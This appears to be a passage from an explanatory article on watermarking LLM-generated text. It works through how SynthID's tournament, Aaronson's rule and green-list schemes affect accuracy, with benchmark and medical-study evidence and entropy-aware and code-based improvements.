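Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), the guide to the public version, recommends 20 to 30 keys. Thirty rounds would require more than a billion candidates, so in practice the software calculates each token's chance of winning. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) explains that each round produces a new distribution, which is that of the winner between two independent draws from the previous one.

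The arithmetic for one round is short. Write g for a token's 0 or 1, and G for the combined probability of all the tokens that have a 1. Working through the possible opponents shows that the round changes a token's probability from p to

p × (1 + g − G)

A favoured token gains probability and the others lose it. But every assignment of 0s and 1s is as likely as the one with the 0s and 1s swapped. A token's multipliers in these two assignments add up to 2, so its average multiplier is 1. Each later round has its own key and preserves the average in the same way.

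A model might be 90% sure that Newton published the *Principia* in 1687 and give 1686 the other 10%, treating each year as one token. If only "1687" has a 1, it loses only when both draws are "1686", so it wins 99% of the time. If only "1686" has a 1, "1687" wins only when both draws are "1687", which happens 81% of the time. The average of 99% and 81% is 90%. When both years have the same number, the winner is picked at random from the two draws, so "1687" again has a 90% chance.

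With three candidates in a match, the same two cases give 99.9% and 72.9%, and the average falls to 86.4%. Including ties, the model writes the correct year 88.2% of the time. This figure falls towards 70% as the number of candidates grows. The likely year is almost always among the candidates, so extra draws help it very little when it has the 1. When it doesn't, each extra draw gives "1686" another chance to appear and win. The guarantee holds only for matches of two, and Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate setting that strengthens the mark but somewhat reduces quality.

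A predictable token weakens this watermark for much the same reason as it weakens Aaronson's. If both candidates are "Paris", they have the same number, and the match can't favour anything. The signal therefore depends on how often two independent draws differ. The chance that they coincide has a name, the collision probability, which *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) takes over from Google's own supplement. The winner of the first round has a 1 with probability

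½ + ¼ × (1 − collision probability)

For the four weather words this is 68.8%, and for "Paris" and "Lyon" it is 50.05%. Later rounds tend to add less because earlier rounds have already reduced the variety among the candidates. Dathathri and colleagues found that the tournament was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule at the same length of text, especially at low temperatures. This is an improvement for predictable text, but a pair of identical candidates still provides no evidence in any tournament.

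### Twenty million Gemini responses

The mathematics concerns idealised software. Dathathri and colleagues tested whether Gemini's users noticed a difference in practice. They sent some requests to a model with the watermark and some to the same model without it, then compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Over nearly 20 million responses, the rates differed by no more than about 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

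An experiment of that size would have shown any general decline in quality that users cared about. It tells us much less about whether dates and doses were correct, since people can give a thumbs up to an answer without knowing that it is wrong.

Question-answering benchmarks are more relevant because they have an answer key. Fernandez and colleagues ran Meta's LLaMA models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, without reference material. The scores below are for the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The ranges cover seven settings for the number of preceding tokens used in the hash.

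| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 21.72% | 56.89% |
| Aaronson's rule | 21.69% to 21.80% | 56.85% to 56.88% |
| Green-list rule, bias of 1 | 19.50% to 20.78% | 54.90% to 55.65% |

This view predicts the difference between the two methods. Even a mild bias lowered the model's score on factual questions by one or two points, while Aaronson's rule barely lowered it.

But the results are almost too steady. On a programming test in the same study, the model scored 12.80% both without a watermark and at all seven settings of Aaronson's rule. New random choices would normally shift such a score by a problem or two. The model was most likely picking its top token nearly every time, in which case the watermark could do little harm. LLaMA is also an old and weak model by 2026 standards.

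Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests, so for now the public evidence on quality comes mostly from Google's experiment and from outsiders working with open models.

### A quiz for readers

Goedecke was one of those outsiders. For *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* (2026), he had an open Qwen model answer ten prompts three times each, using SynthID-Text to watermark one of the three answers to each prompt. Visitors to his website tried to pick out the watermarked answers. Random guessing would average 3.33 out of 10.

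The first 278 people averaged 3.92, and unusually many scored 6. Goedecke found that the marked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who clicked A throughout scored 6. After he reshuffled the answers, 73 new visitors averaged 3.4. Responses later reached about 4,700, with an average of 3.44.

With so many responses, 3.44 is too far above 3.33 to be luck. Goedecke attributes the difference to people who always click A, who would score 4 on the reshuffled quiz. His first-round figures support this explanation. About 16 visitors would have scored exactly 6 by chance in that round, but 51 did. The extra 35 are roughly one visitor in eight. If the same share kept clicking A after the reshuffle, the average would be about 3.42, close to the observed 3.44.

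So readers apparently couldn't see the watermark. But the quiz included only ten marked answers, which thousands of people judged. They were also looking for odd wording, and a wrong date may not look odd.

### What an average over keys promises

The guarantee is that, for a given prompt, each token is exactly as likely as it would be without the watermark, averaged over all the keys the company might have chosen. This guarantee for individual tokens doesn't extend to a whole answer, because when the same few words occur twice in a response, the hash produces the same numbers twice and pushes the model towards the same continuation. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) criticises Aaronson's scheme for this and reports prompts for which the bias is easy to see. Fernandez and colleagues also ran into this problem when the numbers depended on too few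 preceding tokens, and the text repeated itself so much that some of it was unusable.

SynthID-Text addresses this with repeated-context masking. When a run of preceding tokens recurs in a response, the software samples the next token normally, without the watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* explains that marking each context at most once preserves the distribution of the entire text, again on average over keys.

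This result is stronger than any benchmark could provide, because if every possible answer is as likely as before, so is every possible mistake, including kinds nobody has thought to test for. The expected number of wrong dates, invented names and self-contradictions stays the same, provided the software follows the rule exactly and the keyed numbers are as good as random.

A company doesn't average over keys, however. It picks one and may use it for a long time. If the model that is 90% sure of 1687 gives many users answers with the same few words before the date, about one in ten of them reads "1686" when there is no watermark. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and those few words determine the year, so all of these users get the same one, which is right for nine keys out of ten and wrong for the tenth. Google's tournament usually comes close to the same result after 30 rounds. The average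 error rate over keys hasn't changed, but when an error occurs, all of these users get it. A different phrasing leads to different numbers, so the mistakes spread out again over many questions and wordings.

The guarantee for a single response also doesn't cover variety between responses. If a user sends the same prompt ten times, Aaronson's rule in its basic form returns the same text ten times. SynthID-Text keeps some randomness because it samples from the distribution that remains after the last round, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard setting makes responses to one prompt less varied. Their definitions allow for a guarantee that covers several responses together, but the software must then leave a context unmarked if it has already appeared in any of them, so even fewer tokens carry the watermark.

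Most people ask a question only once, so they never notice the loss of variation between answers. The loss matters to someone who asks several times to find out how sure the model is. If the model answers "1687" nine times and "1686" once, that person has a useful warning that the date needs checking, which ten identical answers would not give.

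## The view that accuracy suffers too

A watermark that doesn't change the model's probabilities gets almost no signal from a predictable word, such as "Paris" in an answer naming the capital of France. The argument that accuracy suffers concerns people who need a signal there, such as a teacher checking a page of short answers. To provide it, the watermark has to replace some words that the model gave a fairly high probability, and some of those words will have been right.

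For a one-word answer with only one correct form, this view follows from the ceiling that Huang and colleagues proved. In a longer answer, the ordinary words around a fact can carry the watermark. But the green-list rule adds the same bias to every green token, whether it is a synonym for "cold" or the dose of a drug.

### A bias of 2 on an uncertain fact

Suppose a model gives the right year of a treaty a probability of 0.70 and one wrong year 0.30, with each year a single token. Half the vocabulary is green and the bias is 2, so a green token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.39. If both years are green or both are red, nothing changes. If only the wrong year is green, the probability of the right one falls to

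0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 7.39) = 0.24

and if only the right year is green, it rises to

(0.70 × 7.39) / (0.70 × 7.39 + 0.30) = 0.95

These four cases are equally likely over random lists, so the average accuracy is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.24 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.65. The error rate rises from 30% to 35%.

In an appendix on factuality, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that when a model is unsure, the watermark is as likely to favour the right answer as a wrong one. That is correct, but the two effects differ in size. If the right year starts at a probability of 70%, a favourable list raises it by 25 percentage points and an unfavourable one lowers it by 46, because it has more room to fall than to rise. On average, the bias flattens the distribution, much as a higher temperature would.

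The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence, always with a single rival.

| Right answer without a watermark | Only the rival is green | Only the right answer is green | Average over random lists | Extra errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 99.76% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 54.9% | 98.5% | 83.4% | 66 |
| 70% | 24.0% | 94.5% | 64.6% | 54 |
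| 50% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 5.5% | 76.0% | 35.4% | 54 fewer |

When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9%, the average error rate rises only from 0.10% to about 0.24%, so well-known facts like the capital of France are fairly safe. The increase peaks at roughly 72 extra errors per 1,000 answers, when that probability is about 84%. Accuracy therefore suffers most when the model favours the correct answer by a smaller margin, as it may on questions about a minor treaty or a rarely prescribed drug. If the model favours a wrong answer, flattening the probabilities reduces errors.

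The watermark reduces accuracy more when the right answer has many rivals instead of one. If the other 30% is spread thinly over dozens of wrong years, about half of them are green on any given list, and the right year's average probability drops to 58%. Errors also accumulate over long names. A drug name of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.90 against one rival, comes out right 73% of the time without the watermark and 58% with it. A wrong token can also change the probabilities of everything that follows, an effect called prefix drift.

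### Four early tests with short answers

By the end of 2023, four research groups had measured how green-list watermarks affect question answering. The models they used are weak by current standards, and their results look contradictory at first. Kirchenbauer and colleagues and Fernandez and colleagues used general-knowledge questions. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes short factual questions among its nine tasks. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi asked for short answers about a passage in the prompt in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (2023).

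| Test | Bias | Length of answers | Share of the unmarked score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | 1 | A few words | 2% to 10% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 2 | 5 to 10 tokens | 10% to 12.5% |
| Ajith and colleagues | 0.9 to 2.1 | Short | 10% to 15% in their summary |
| Tu and colleagues, Llama 2 | 10 to 15, or a ban on red tokens | Under 3 words | 24% to 72% |

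Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the bias. For the treaty question, a bias of 1 lowers the average from 70% to 68%, and a bias of 2 lowers it to 65%. At a bias of 1, LLaMA lost one or two points, which is 2% to 4% of its score on TriviaQA and 4% to 10% of its score on Natural Questions, where it answered far fewer questions correctly. On arithmetic word problems, its score rose at four of the seven settings and fell at three, which looks more like chance.

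Tu and colleagues tuned each watermark until the detector caught about 95% of marked texts across all nine tasks. Four of those tasks had very short answers, so only extreme settings could reach the target. For the standard green-list rule, they made a tenth of the vocabulary green and set the bias to 10, which multiplies a green token's weight by about 22,000. If "Lyon" is green and "Paris" is red, a model that gives "Paris" a 99.9% probability will write "Lyon" 96% of the time. With a green list that small, two green tokens in a row give a z-score above 4. The detector caught 90% of the factual answers, and the score for factual knowledge fell from 17.8 to 7.7.

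They also tried a gentler target of 70%. With three of the four watermarks, the detector flagged none of the factual answers, yet the scores still fell by 17% to 23%. Three quarters of the vocabulary was green at those settings, so even a text of only green tokens would need to be roughly 50 tokens long to be flagged. This is the closest thing in the early literature to a direct test of the claim that a detectable watermark must reduce accuracy, and it strongly supports that claim for answers of two or three words.

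The drop in the factual score doesn't show that facts are more fragile than other text, because the same settings made almost all the output much worse. GPT-4 compared open-ended answers from Llama 2 with those of an older OpenAI model and rated Llama 2's better 55% of the time without a watermark, but about 1% of the time or less with one. Ajith and colleagues also object that many combinations of bias and green-list size give the same detection rate, and that Tu and colleagues chose among them more or less arbitrarily. An appendix to *WaterBench* supports this objection, since a second combination with nearly the same overall detection rate lowered the factual score by 73% instead of 57%.

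For their own test, Ajith and colleagues searched for the combination that disturbed the model's text least at each detection rate. With the standard green-list rule, LLaMA 7B's accuracy fell as the watermark got stronger. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP are sets of questions about a supplied passage, and DROP also requires some counting or arithmetic.

| Detection rate on 50 tokens of free text | Score lost on SQuAD 2.0 | Score lost on DROP |
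|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12% |
| 75% | 7% | 14% |
| 95% | 16% | 22% |

These detection rates apply to ordinary prose. The watermark would be much harder to detect in the short answers themselves, so the operator gives up accuracy without being able to find the mark in the answers that got worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw both effects in their quiz, where one model's score fell from 37.4% to 33.6% and another's from 29.6% to 25.9%, while the marked answers had average z-scores of only 0.40 and 0.26. The losses amount to one in ten of the first model's correct answers and one in eight of the second's, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues regarded a drop of less than four points as small.

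Ajith and colleagues suggest that stronger models may lose less, because two better LLaMA models kept slightly more of their scores on average over nine tasks. On the short-answer tasks, however, the stronger models lost more. With the green-list rule at the middle strength, the loss on SQuAD 2.0 was 7% for LLaMA 7B, 9% for the 13B model and 13% for Llama 2 7B, and the losses on DROP were 14%, 19% and 21%. Individual results are noisy, though. No theory of watermarking predicts a gain, but Mistral 7B's score on DROP rose by 29% at the same strength.

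### Greedy decoding, fixed labels and partial credit

The way a test picks and scores answers also affects how much accuracy is lost. Kirchenbauer et al. and Ajith et al. both used greedy decoding for short answers, meaning the model always outputs its most likely token. Kirchenbauer et al. considered this close to a worst case, because the watermark could only leave the model's best answer in place or move the model away from it. Ajith et al. attributed their mild losses to greedy decoding, because the best answer is usually much more likely than the alternatives.

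These findings are compatible because greedy decoding reduces the watermark's effect on accuracy when the model is confident and increases it when the model is unsure. With one rival answer and a bias of 2, the top answer changes only if the rival alone is green and the model is less than 88% sure. Above 88%, the answer never changes. At 70%, a model that would always have been right with greedy decoding is wrong on a quarter of random lists, a loss of 25 points compared with five with sampling. Even then, greedy decoding gives more correct answers than sampling does, with or without the watermark.

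A watermark can bias the answers to yes-or-no questions. In one test, every prompt ended with "Answer:", so the hash produced the same green list for the answer each time. If "yes" was green and "no" was red, the watermark pushed every answer towards "yes". Ajith and colleagues calculated that a watermark of middling strength had a 19% chance of reducing Meta's OPT model to the accuracy of random guessing. The average loss across keys would be modest, but an operator whose key produced such a green list would see the full effect on every question in that format.

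Multiple-choice tests can hide such damage. Ajith and colleagues found losses of only about 7% on two tests whose answer options averaged 17 and 34 words. They compared the probability the model gave to each option rather than having it write an answer. Over that many words, every option contains a similar share of green tokens, so the ranking rarely changed. The small losses are therefore weak evidence about a model that has to write a date itself.

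The measured loss is also smaller when answers receive partial credit. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored overlapping words instead of exact matches, the loss was about 9% for both models, which suggests that the watermark had sometimes changed only the form of the answer. But an answer with high overlap can still contain a serious mistake. In a translation example from Ajith and colleagues, the original sentence describes a man facing ten counts of murder, but the watermarked model's German translation has him convicted of them, even though most of the words still match.

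They offer that sentence as an example of the factual errors a watermark can cause, but don't count how often such errors occur. Another of their examples is less convincing, because the unmarked translation changed the release date from 2021 to 2011, while the watermarked one replaced the year with "next year".

### A test on medical text

In a September 2025 study, Hastuti and colleagues tried to measure the harm from watermarking in text where a wrong word matters more. They tested the green-list rule; SWEET, which applies that rule only at tokens above a set entropy; and two distribution-preserving methods, DiPmark and EXP-edit. GPT-4o compared marked and unmarked texts and rated each from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. The researchers then combined the ratings into a single score, giving relevance and accuracy twice the weight of coherence.

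For answers to medical questions, the rating for factual accuracy fell with every method and every model:

| Fall in rated factual accuracy | Meditron 7B | BioMistral 7B | MedLlama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list rule | 4.8% | 12.1% | 3.7% |
| SWEET | 7.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| DiPmark | 8.1% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| EXP-edit | 16.3% | 15.9% | 6.3% |

Accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, which is hard to dismiss as chance. But if the bias were the cause, the two distribution-preserving methods should have done clearly better than the others, and they didn't. EXP-edit, one of the two, had the worst result on two of the three models. SWEET, which is meant to leave predictable words unchanged, did worse than the plain green-list rule on two models.

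The paper also concludes that factuality often suffers more than fluency. Averaged over all methods and tasks, however, GPT-4o's ratings fell by 12.4% for relevance, 11.6% for coherence and 11.1% for factual accuracy. An automatic measure of consistency with the reference answers scored the green-list text slightly higher than the unmarked text, 0.273 against 0.264. GPT-4o is probably more reliable than the automatic measure, since its accuracy ratings agreed more closely with those of six human reviewers, two of them medical practitioners, though the correlation was only about 0.6.

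Hastuti and colleagues warn about highly predictable disease names, but they measured entropies mostly between 2 and 4 for such names, at least as high as for the weather word that follows "The weather today was cold and". At that entropy, the model has more than one plausible choice. The term may have real synonyms, or the model may lack the information to pick the right disease, which is where a watermark's bias does the most harm. With a watermark, the median entropy of terms such as "pain", "infection" and "cancer" rose further, which the researchers interpret as a loss of confidence.

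They then looked for wrong terms directly, using software to pick out disease names that were absent from the reference text. A name counted as a hallucination if its meaning was too far from the original. The hallucination rate rose by 3.1 percentage points with the green-list rule and 3.2 with SWEET, but by only 0.6 with DiPmark and 1.8 with EXP-edit. Unlike the ratings, these results were worse for biased watermarks than for the others, as the arithmetic predicts.

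However, the test for a wrong meaning is crude. In one example, a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine led the watermarked model to mention amphetamine, which the paper calls unrelated. But the two drugs are close chemical relatives, and companies once sold amphetamine as a decongestant. A better example of an error from the same output is "chlorphenaminesine", which is not a drug. It looks like the name of a real antihistamine that went wrong partway through, which can happen when a name spans several tokens and one of them is on the red list.

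### Three objections to the medical study

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) call these findings unreliable in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*. They say that Hastuti and colleagues used instruction-tuned models without chat templates, cut answers off at 25 tokens, and had no paired unmarked baseline for measuring hallucinations. Their own tests suggest that steady exam scores can hide damage to a model's reasoning.

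A chat template is the set of markers showing where the user's question ends and the model's answer should begin. Without it, a model trained for conversation may ramble or add more questions, so its answers are poor even before a watermark is added. The paper says that each prompt contained only the question, with no further instructions, which fits the objection. The objection matters less for Meditron, the main model in the study, because its makers adapted it by further training on medical text rather than on conversations. The marked and unmarked texts also shared this handicap, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. But it makes the results a poor guide to how a properly configured medical assistant would perform.

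The objection about length conflicts with the paper's statement that answers and completed passages ran to about 200 tokens. The questionnaire for human reviewers includes a generated answer of more than 100 words about a genetic disorder. The reported detection rates also suggest longer texts. A 25-token text that is 80% green has an expected z-score of only 3, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates above 99% and no false positives for two of the models. If a 25-token limit applied anywhere, it was more likely in the summaries, where detection was much worse.

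The missing baseline is the most serious of the three, but it affects only the count of new disease names. GPT-4o and the human reviewers rated marked and unmarked answers to the same question together. For the count, Hastuti and colleagues report 3.6 to 4.4 disease names per 200 tokens of watermarked text that don't appear in the reference, but give no matching figure for unmarked text. A model that answers a question in its own words will mention some conditions that the reference leaves out, even without a watermark. The researchers do say that the hallucination rate rose compared with unmarked text, but without matched pairs readers can't tell how many of the wrong terms the watermark caused.

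Based on this study, watermarking probably lowered the quality of these models' medical answers somewhat. The results don't show how often a watermark changed a correct drug, disease or dose to a wrong one, which a patient would need to know.

### Gruber's objection of principle

Some critics object to any loss, however small. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool must not give up "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about where a text came from. Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, published the piece in August, the day after Anthropic explained how Claude's mark works.

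Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer might have a reason to prefer one. He also accepts some loss of quality in exchange for speed and a lower price, because both matter to him as a user, but he objects that a watermark makes the text neither faster to produce nor cheaper for the person who asked for it.

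The usual reply is that watermarking does no harm if the choice was random anyway. In the blog post *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, which covers the dispute, Keyvan (2026) quotes the writer Daniel Jalkut, who compares watermarking to reversing the digits of every random number. The numbers change but are as random as before. Gruber answered that he hoped this was true but thought it "highly unlikely".

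The reply works only for some watermarks. Gruber describes a system of green and red lists that makes green words a little more likely, and he is right that such a system makes the output worse. The treaty question goes from 30% wrong to 35% wrong, and the extra errors only help detection. But Claude's mark is distribution-preserving, so the model would still be wrong 30% of the time on average over keys, and Gruber's complaint would really be about sampling. Whether that holds over a whole answer has to be tested, and the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that it may not.

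Keyvan sides with Gruber for a different reason, which is that Google acknowledges watermarking makes repeated answers less varied. Keyvan argues that this wouldn't happen if the company had merely swapped one set of random numbers for another. The post cites a small test in which the consultant Natzir Turrado asked a watermarked model five times to describe a trip to the coast. Four of the answers opened almost identically, while the unwatermarked model's openings varied more. Five answers are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with Google's account.

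Gruber's standard is also easier to defend for facts than for synonyms. Readers lose little when "jumped" replaces "leaped", and many would accept that change to know which texts came from a machine, but far fewer would accept a wrong drug dose for that purpose, even once in a thousand answers.

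## The view that better design can recover much of the loss

The green-list rule adds the same bias to words that have no good substitute as to words that do, and its detector counts both equally. Several research teams argue that much of the damage in the early tests came from treating the two alike. Factual prose has replaceable words between its names and dates, so a better scheme would put the watermark in those words and look for it there.

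Most of the evidence for this view comes from code. Programs are short and highly predictable, and a wrong token often makes them fail automatic tests. But code is an imperfect stand-in for factual answers, because a programmer can give a variable almost any name, while a question about the capital of France has only one correct answer.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

One program from a marked model went wrong at the word after "return". The model's first choice was "sum", which was correct, but the lists happened to make "sum" red and "mean" green, so the model wrote "mean". Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, give this example to introduce SWEET, which works like this:

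1. The software calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is below a fixed threshold, the software samples the token without a watermark.
3. If the entropy is above the threshold, the software applies the green-list rule.
4. To check a text, the detector runs the model over it again, discards the low-entropy tokens and calculates the usual z-score from the rest.

The last step improves detection because forced tokens add random variation but no signal. In a 200-token passage where half the tokens are forced and 80% of the free ones are green, counting only the free tokens raises the z-score from 4.2 to 6.0. The benefit grows as free tokens become rarer. If one token in ten is free, the ordinary detector needs about 4,400 tokens for an expected score of 4, while SWEET needs about 440. If one in a hundred is free, the figures are about 440,000 and 4,400. According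 to Lattimore's proof, a detector must give free positions this kind of extra weight to do much better.

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open model for writing code. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked program scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the share of programs that passed their tests at the best setting with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

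| Programming test | No watermark | Green-list rule | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

On HumanEval, SWEET recovered nearly all of the loss. The results on MBPP and DS-1000 make it look somewhat better than it is, because the green-list watermark was set to a strength that also detected more programs (72% against 55% on MBPP, and 79% against 65% on DS-1000, at a false-positive rate of 5%). Part of the green-list method's larger loss therefore came from using a stronger watermark. But when Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against detection over many settings, SWEET did better on all three tests.

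In the same experiment, adding randomness instead of using what was already there made the watermark easier to detect but the code less likely to work. EXP-EDIT, a distribution-preserving watermark, didn't reduce the pass rate on HumanEval, but its AUROC was only 0.49. Raising the sampling temperature to 1 increased the AUROC to 0.73 but cut the pass rate from 33.6% to 19.3%.

SWEET's entropy threshold needs tuning. Raising it leaves more tokens unmarked, so the programs get closer to those of the unmarked model. Detection improves at first, then declines once too few tokens carry the watermark. If a model has only partly learned a date, the entropy at that point would be above most thresholds, so SWEET would apply the full bias. This may be one reason why SWEET didn't protect accuracy in the medical tests by Hastuti and colleagues.

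### Weighting tokens by their entropy

SWEET counts a token that is just above the threshold as much as one that could have been almost anything. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replace the threshold with a sliding scale. In the simplest version of their detector, called EWD, each token's weight W is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value. The z-score becomes

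z = (sum of W over green tokens − γ × sum of W) / √(γ(1 − γ) × sum of W²)

Suppose a 100-token answer contains the following mixture, with half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2. The green-token counts are expected values.

| Type of token | Tokens | Green | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forced as "Paris" | 60 | 30 | 0.0007 |
| As free as the word after "My favorite fruit is" | 20 | 15 | 0.18 |
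| As free as the word after "The weather today was cold and" | 20 | 16 | 0.27 |

The ordinary detector finds 61 green tokens where chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The z-score is 2.2, just below the threshold of 2.3 for a false-positive rate of 1%. With weights, the green tokens add up to 7.04 where chance would give 4.52, with a standard deviation of 0.73. This raises the z-score to 3.5, which is above the threshold.

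This weighting does not raise the score of unmarked text, because the weights depend on entropy and not on colour. Unlike EWD, SWEET requires a threshold. It would also score 3.5 here with a threshold of 1 bit, but a threshold of 1.5 bits would exclude the fruit-like tokens and lower the score to 2.7.

EWD changes only the detector, so it can't undo damage to the text. Lu and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same StarCoder programs, which they had marked with the plain green-list rule. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary detector detected 33% of the marked HumanEval programs, SWEET's detected 46% and EWD's detected 47%. On MBPP the rates were 12%, 41% and 57%.

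They also generated 200-token reports on basketball games from tables of statistics. All three detectors, including the ordinary one, detected the watermark in every report. These reports are full of names and scores, like the ice-hockey report whose watermark Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect, but the model evidently had enough choice in the wording around the numbers. The model was small and specially trained, and a larger one might be more predictable.

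The weakness of both methods is that detection requires knowing how predictable each token was when the model wrote it. This takes access to the model and, ideally, the original prompt. Lu and colleagues repeated the MBPP test with a generic instruction in place of the real prompts. EWD's lead over the ordinary detector shrank from 0.33 to 0.10 on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed programs and false alarms.

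The missing prompt could matter even more for factual answers. After "When did Newton publish the *Principia*?", a model is almost certain to write "1687", but a detector that has only the answer could estimate that other years were also likely. It would then give "1687" a large weight, even though the key had hardly any influence on it.

### Estimating entropy without the original model

A company that checks its own model's text already has the model, so the extra step mainly adds computing time. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it roughly doubled detection time, to 0.08 seconds per text. For outsiders such as a university or a newspaper to check text, the company would have to hand over the model or run every check itself.

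Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, avoid this by training a small network to guess whether the large model's next token had high or low entropy. Predicting the exact entropy proved difficult, but classifying it as high or low was enough. A separate routine adjusts the threshold for each text. The network and the language encoder that feeds it have about 130 million parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for the StarCoder model they replace at detection.

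On HumanEval, at a false-positive rate of 5%, this system detected 78.7% of marked programs. SWEET detected 78.9% with the full model but only 61.5% with a smaller, 1-billion-parameter StarCoder. On MBPP, the system matched SWEET at about 53%, while EWD with the full model reached 68%. The small network was trained on MBPP problems, so HumanEval is the better test of how it performs on new material.

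Neither test shows that the approach would work for facts. In code, syntax is a good clue to what comes next, and a small network can easily learn such patterns. Gu and colleagues give the example of "import numpy as np", whose last word has an entropy of only 0.048. But whether the year of a minor treaty was forced depends on whether the large model had learned that treaty, and the small network can't get that information from the wording of the sentence.

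### Better use of the shared random numbers

A different group of methods leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average and tries to get more evidence from each token. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, treat this as an optimisation problem. At each step, the key supplies a random number s that both the software and the detector can compute. A fixed table gives every token x a score f(x, s), and the detector averages the scores over the text. The goal is to maximise the gap

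average of f(x, s) in marked text − average of f(x, s) in unmarked text

The designer chooses the table first and has to plan for the worst distribution the model might produce. The software then uses the actual distribution to pair tokens with values of a random number, s, so that high scores come up as often as possible. Averaged over all values of s, each token must keep its original probability.

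The worst case for watermarking depends on how certain the model can be. Tsur and colleagues concentrate on distributions that give one token at least half the probability, because these made up over 90% of the distributions they measured in three open models, on financial questions and code. Among these, the hardest distribution to watermark has two candidate tokens, one much more likely than the other.

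If the scores can only be 0 or 1, the table gives each token a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each value of s. Where two tokens have the same digit, choosing between them provides no evidence, so the strings should differ in as many places as possible. Designers of error-correcting codes face the same problem, because messages must stay distinguishable even after some digits are corrupted. SimplexWater takes its table from a known solution, the simplex code. For four tokens, the strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and any two differ in two of the three places.

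Suppose the model gives 1687 a probability of 90% and 1686 the other 10%, and their strings are 011 and 101. When s is 1, only "1686" scores a point, so the software writes "1686" 30% of the time. When s is 2 or 3, it always writes "1687". Since the three values of s are equally likely, "1686" still appears 10% of the time overall. The average score rises from 0.67 in unmarked text to 0.77, and this gain of 0.10 equals the probability of the less likely year. For "Paris" and "Lyon", the gain would be 0.001.

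With a full vocabulary, any two strings in the simplex code differ in almost exactly half their places. Random green lists match this on average, so SimplexWater's advantage over the green-list rule probably comes mostly from how it pairs tokens with random numbers.

HeavyWater allows scores of any size. In the example, the software can save "1686" for the 10% of draws in which its score exceeds that of "1687" by the most. The gain then depends on how large those rare leads are. If the top token has probability λ and s can take very many values, the gap is

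∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − λ to u = 1

where Q(u) is the value that the difference between two tokens' scores stays below with probability u. Very large scores are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes this integral larger, so HeavyWater draws its scores from one. Tsur and colleagues prove that Aaronson's rule is a special case of the same design, with scores from a distribution whose tail is lighter.

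When the researchers kept the same hashing but replaced the green-list rule with their own schemes, the evidence on code became up to 250% stronger, measured by the number of zeros in the p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high). A 250% increase would turn a chance of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million. On financial questions, their two schemes needed fewer tokens to reach a chance of 1 in 1,000 than any competitor, including Aaronson's rule and Google's tournament.

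These gains come with little or no loss of average quality, but the software has to solve a small optimisation problem for each token. Most of the experiments used a counter to supply a fresh random number every time. A system that hashes the preceding words sometimes gets the same number twice, so the theory's assumptions hold less well.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

When the model is nearly certain of the next token, most of HeavyWater's extra evidence comes from the times the software writes the less likely token. Giving the key tighter control over when that happens strengthens the evidence, but it also makes the answer depend more on the key.

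Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*, object to this dependence. They compare two watermarks for a model that gives a good token a probability of 80% and a bad one 20%. Under the first, 80% of keys always produce the good token and 20% always produce the bad one. Under the second, half the keys raise the good token's probability to 90% and the other half lower it to 70%. Averaged across keys, the good token's probability is 80% under both watermarks, but only the first has keys that guarantee a bad answer.

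Their own method, STA-1, resembles the second watermark. It samples a token and keeps it if it is green. If the token is red, it samples once more and keeps the second token whatever its colour. The arithmetic is the same as in one round of Google's tournament, so the signal is weak.

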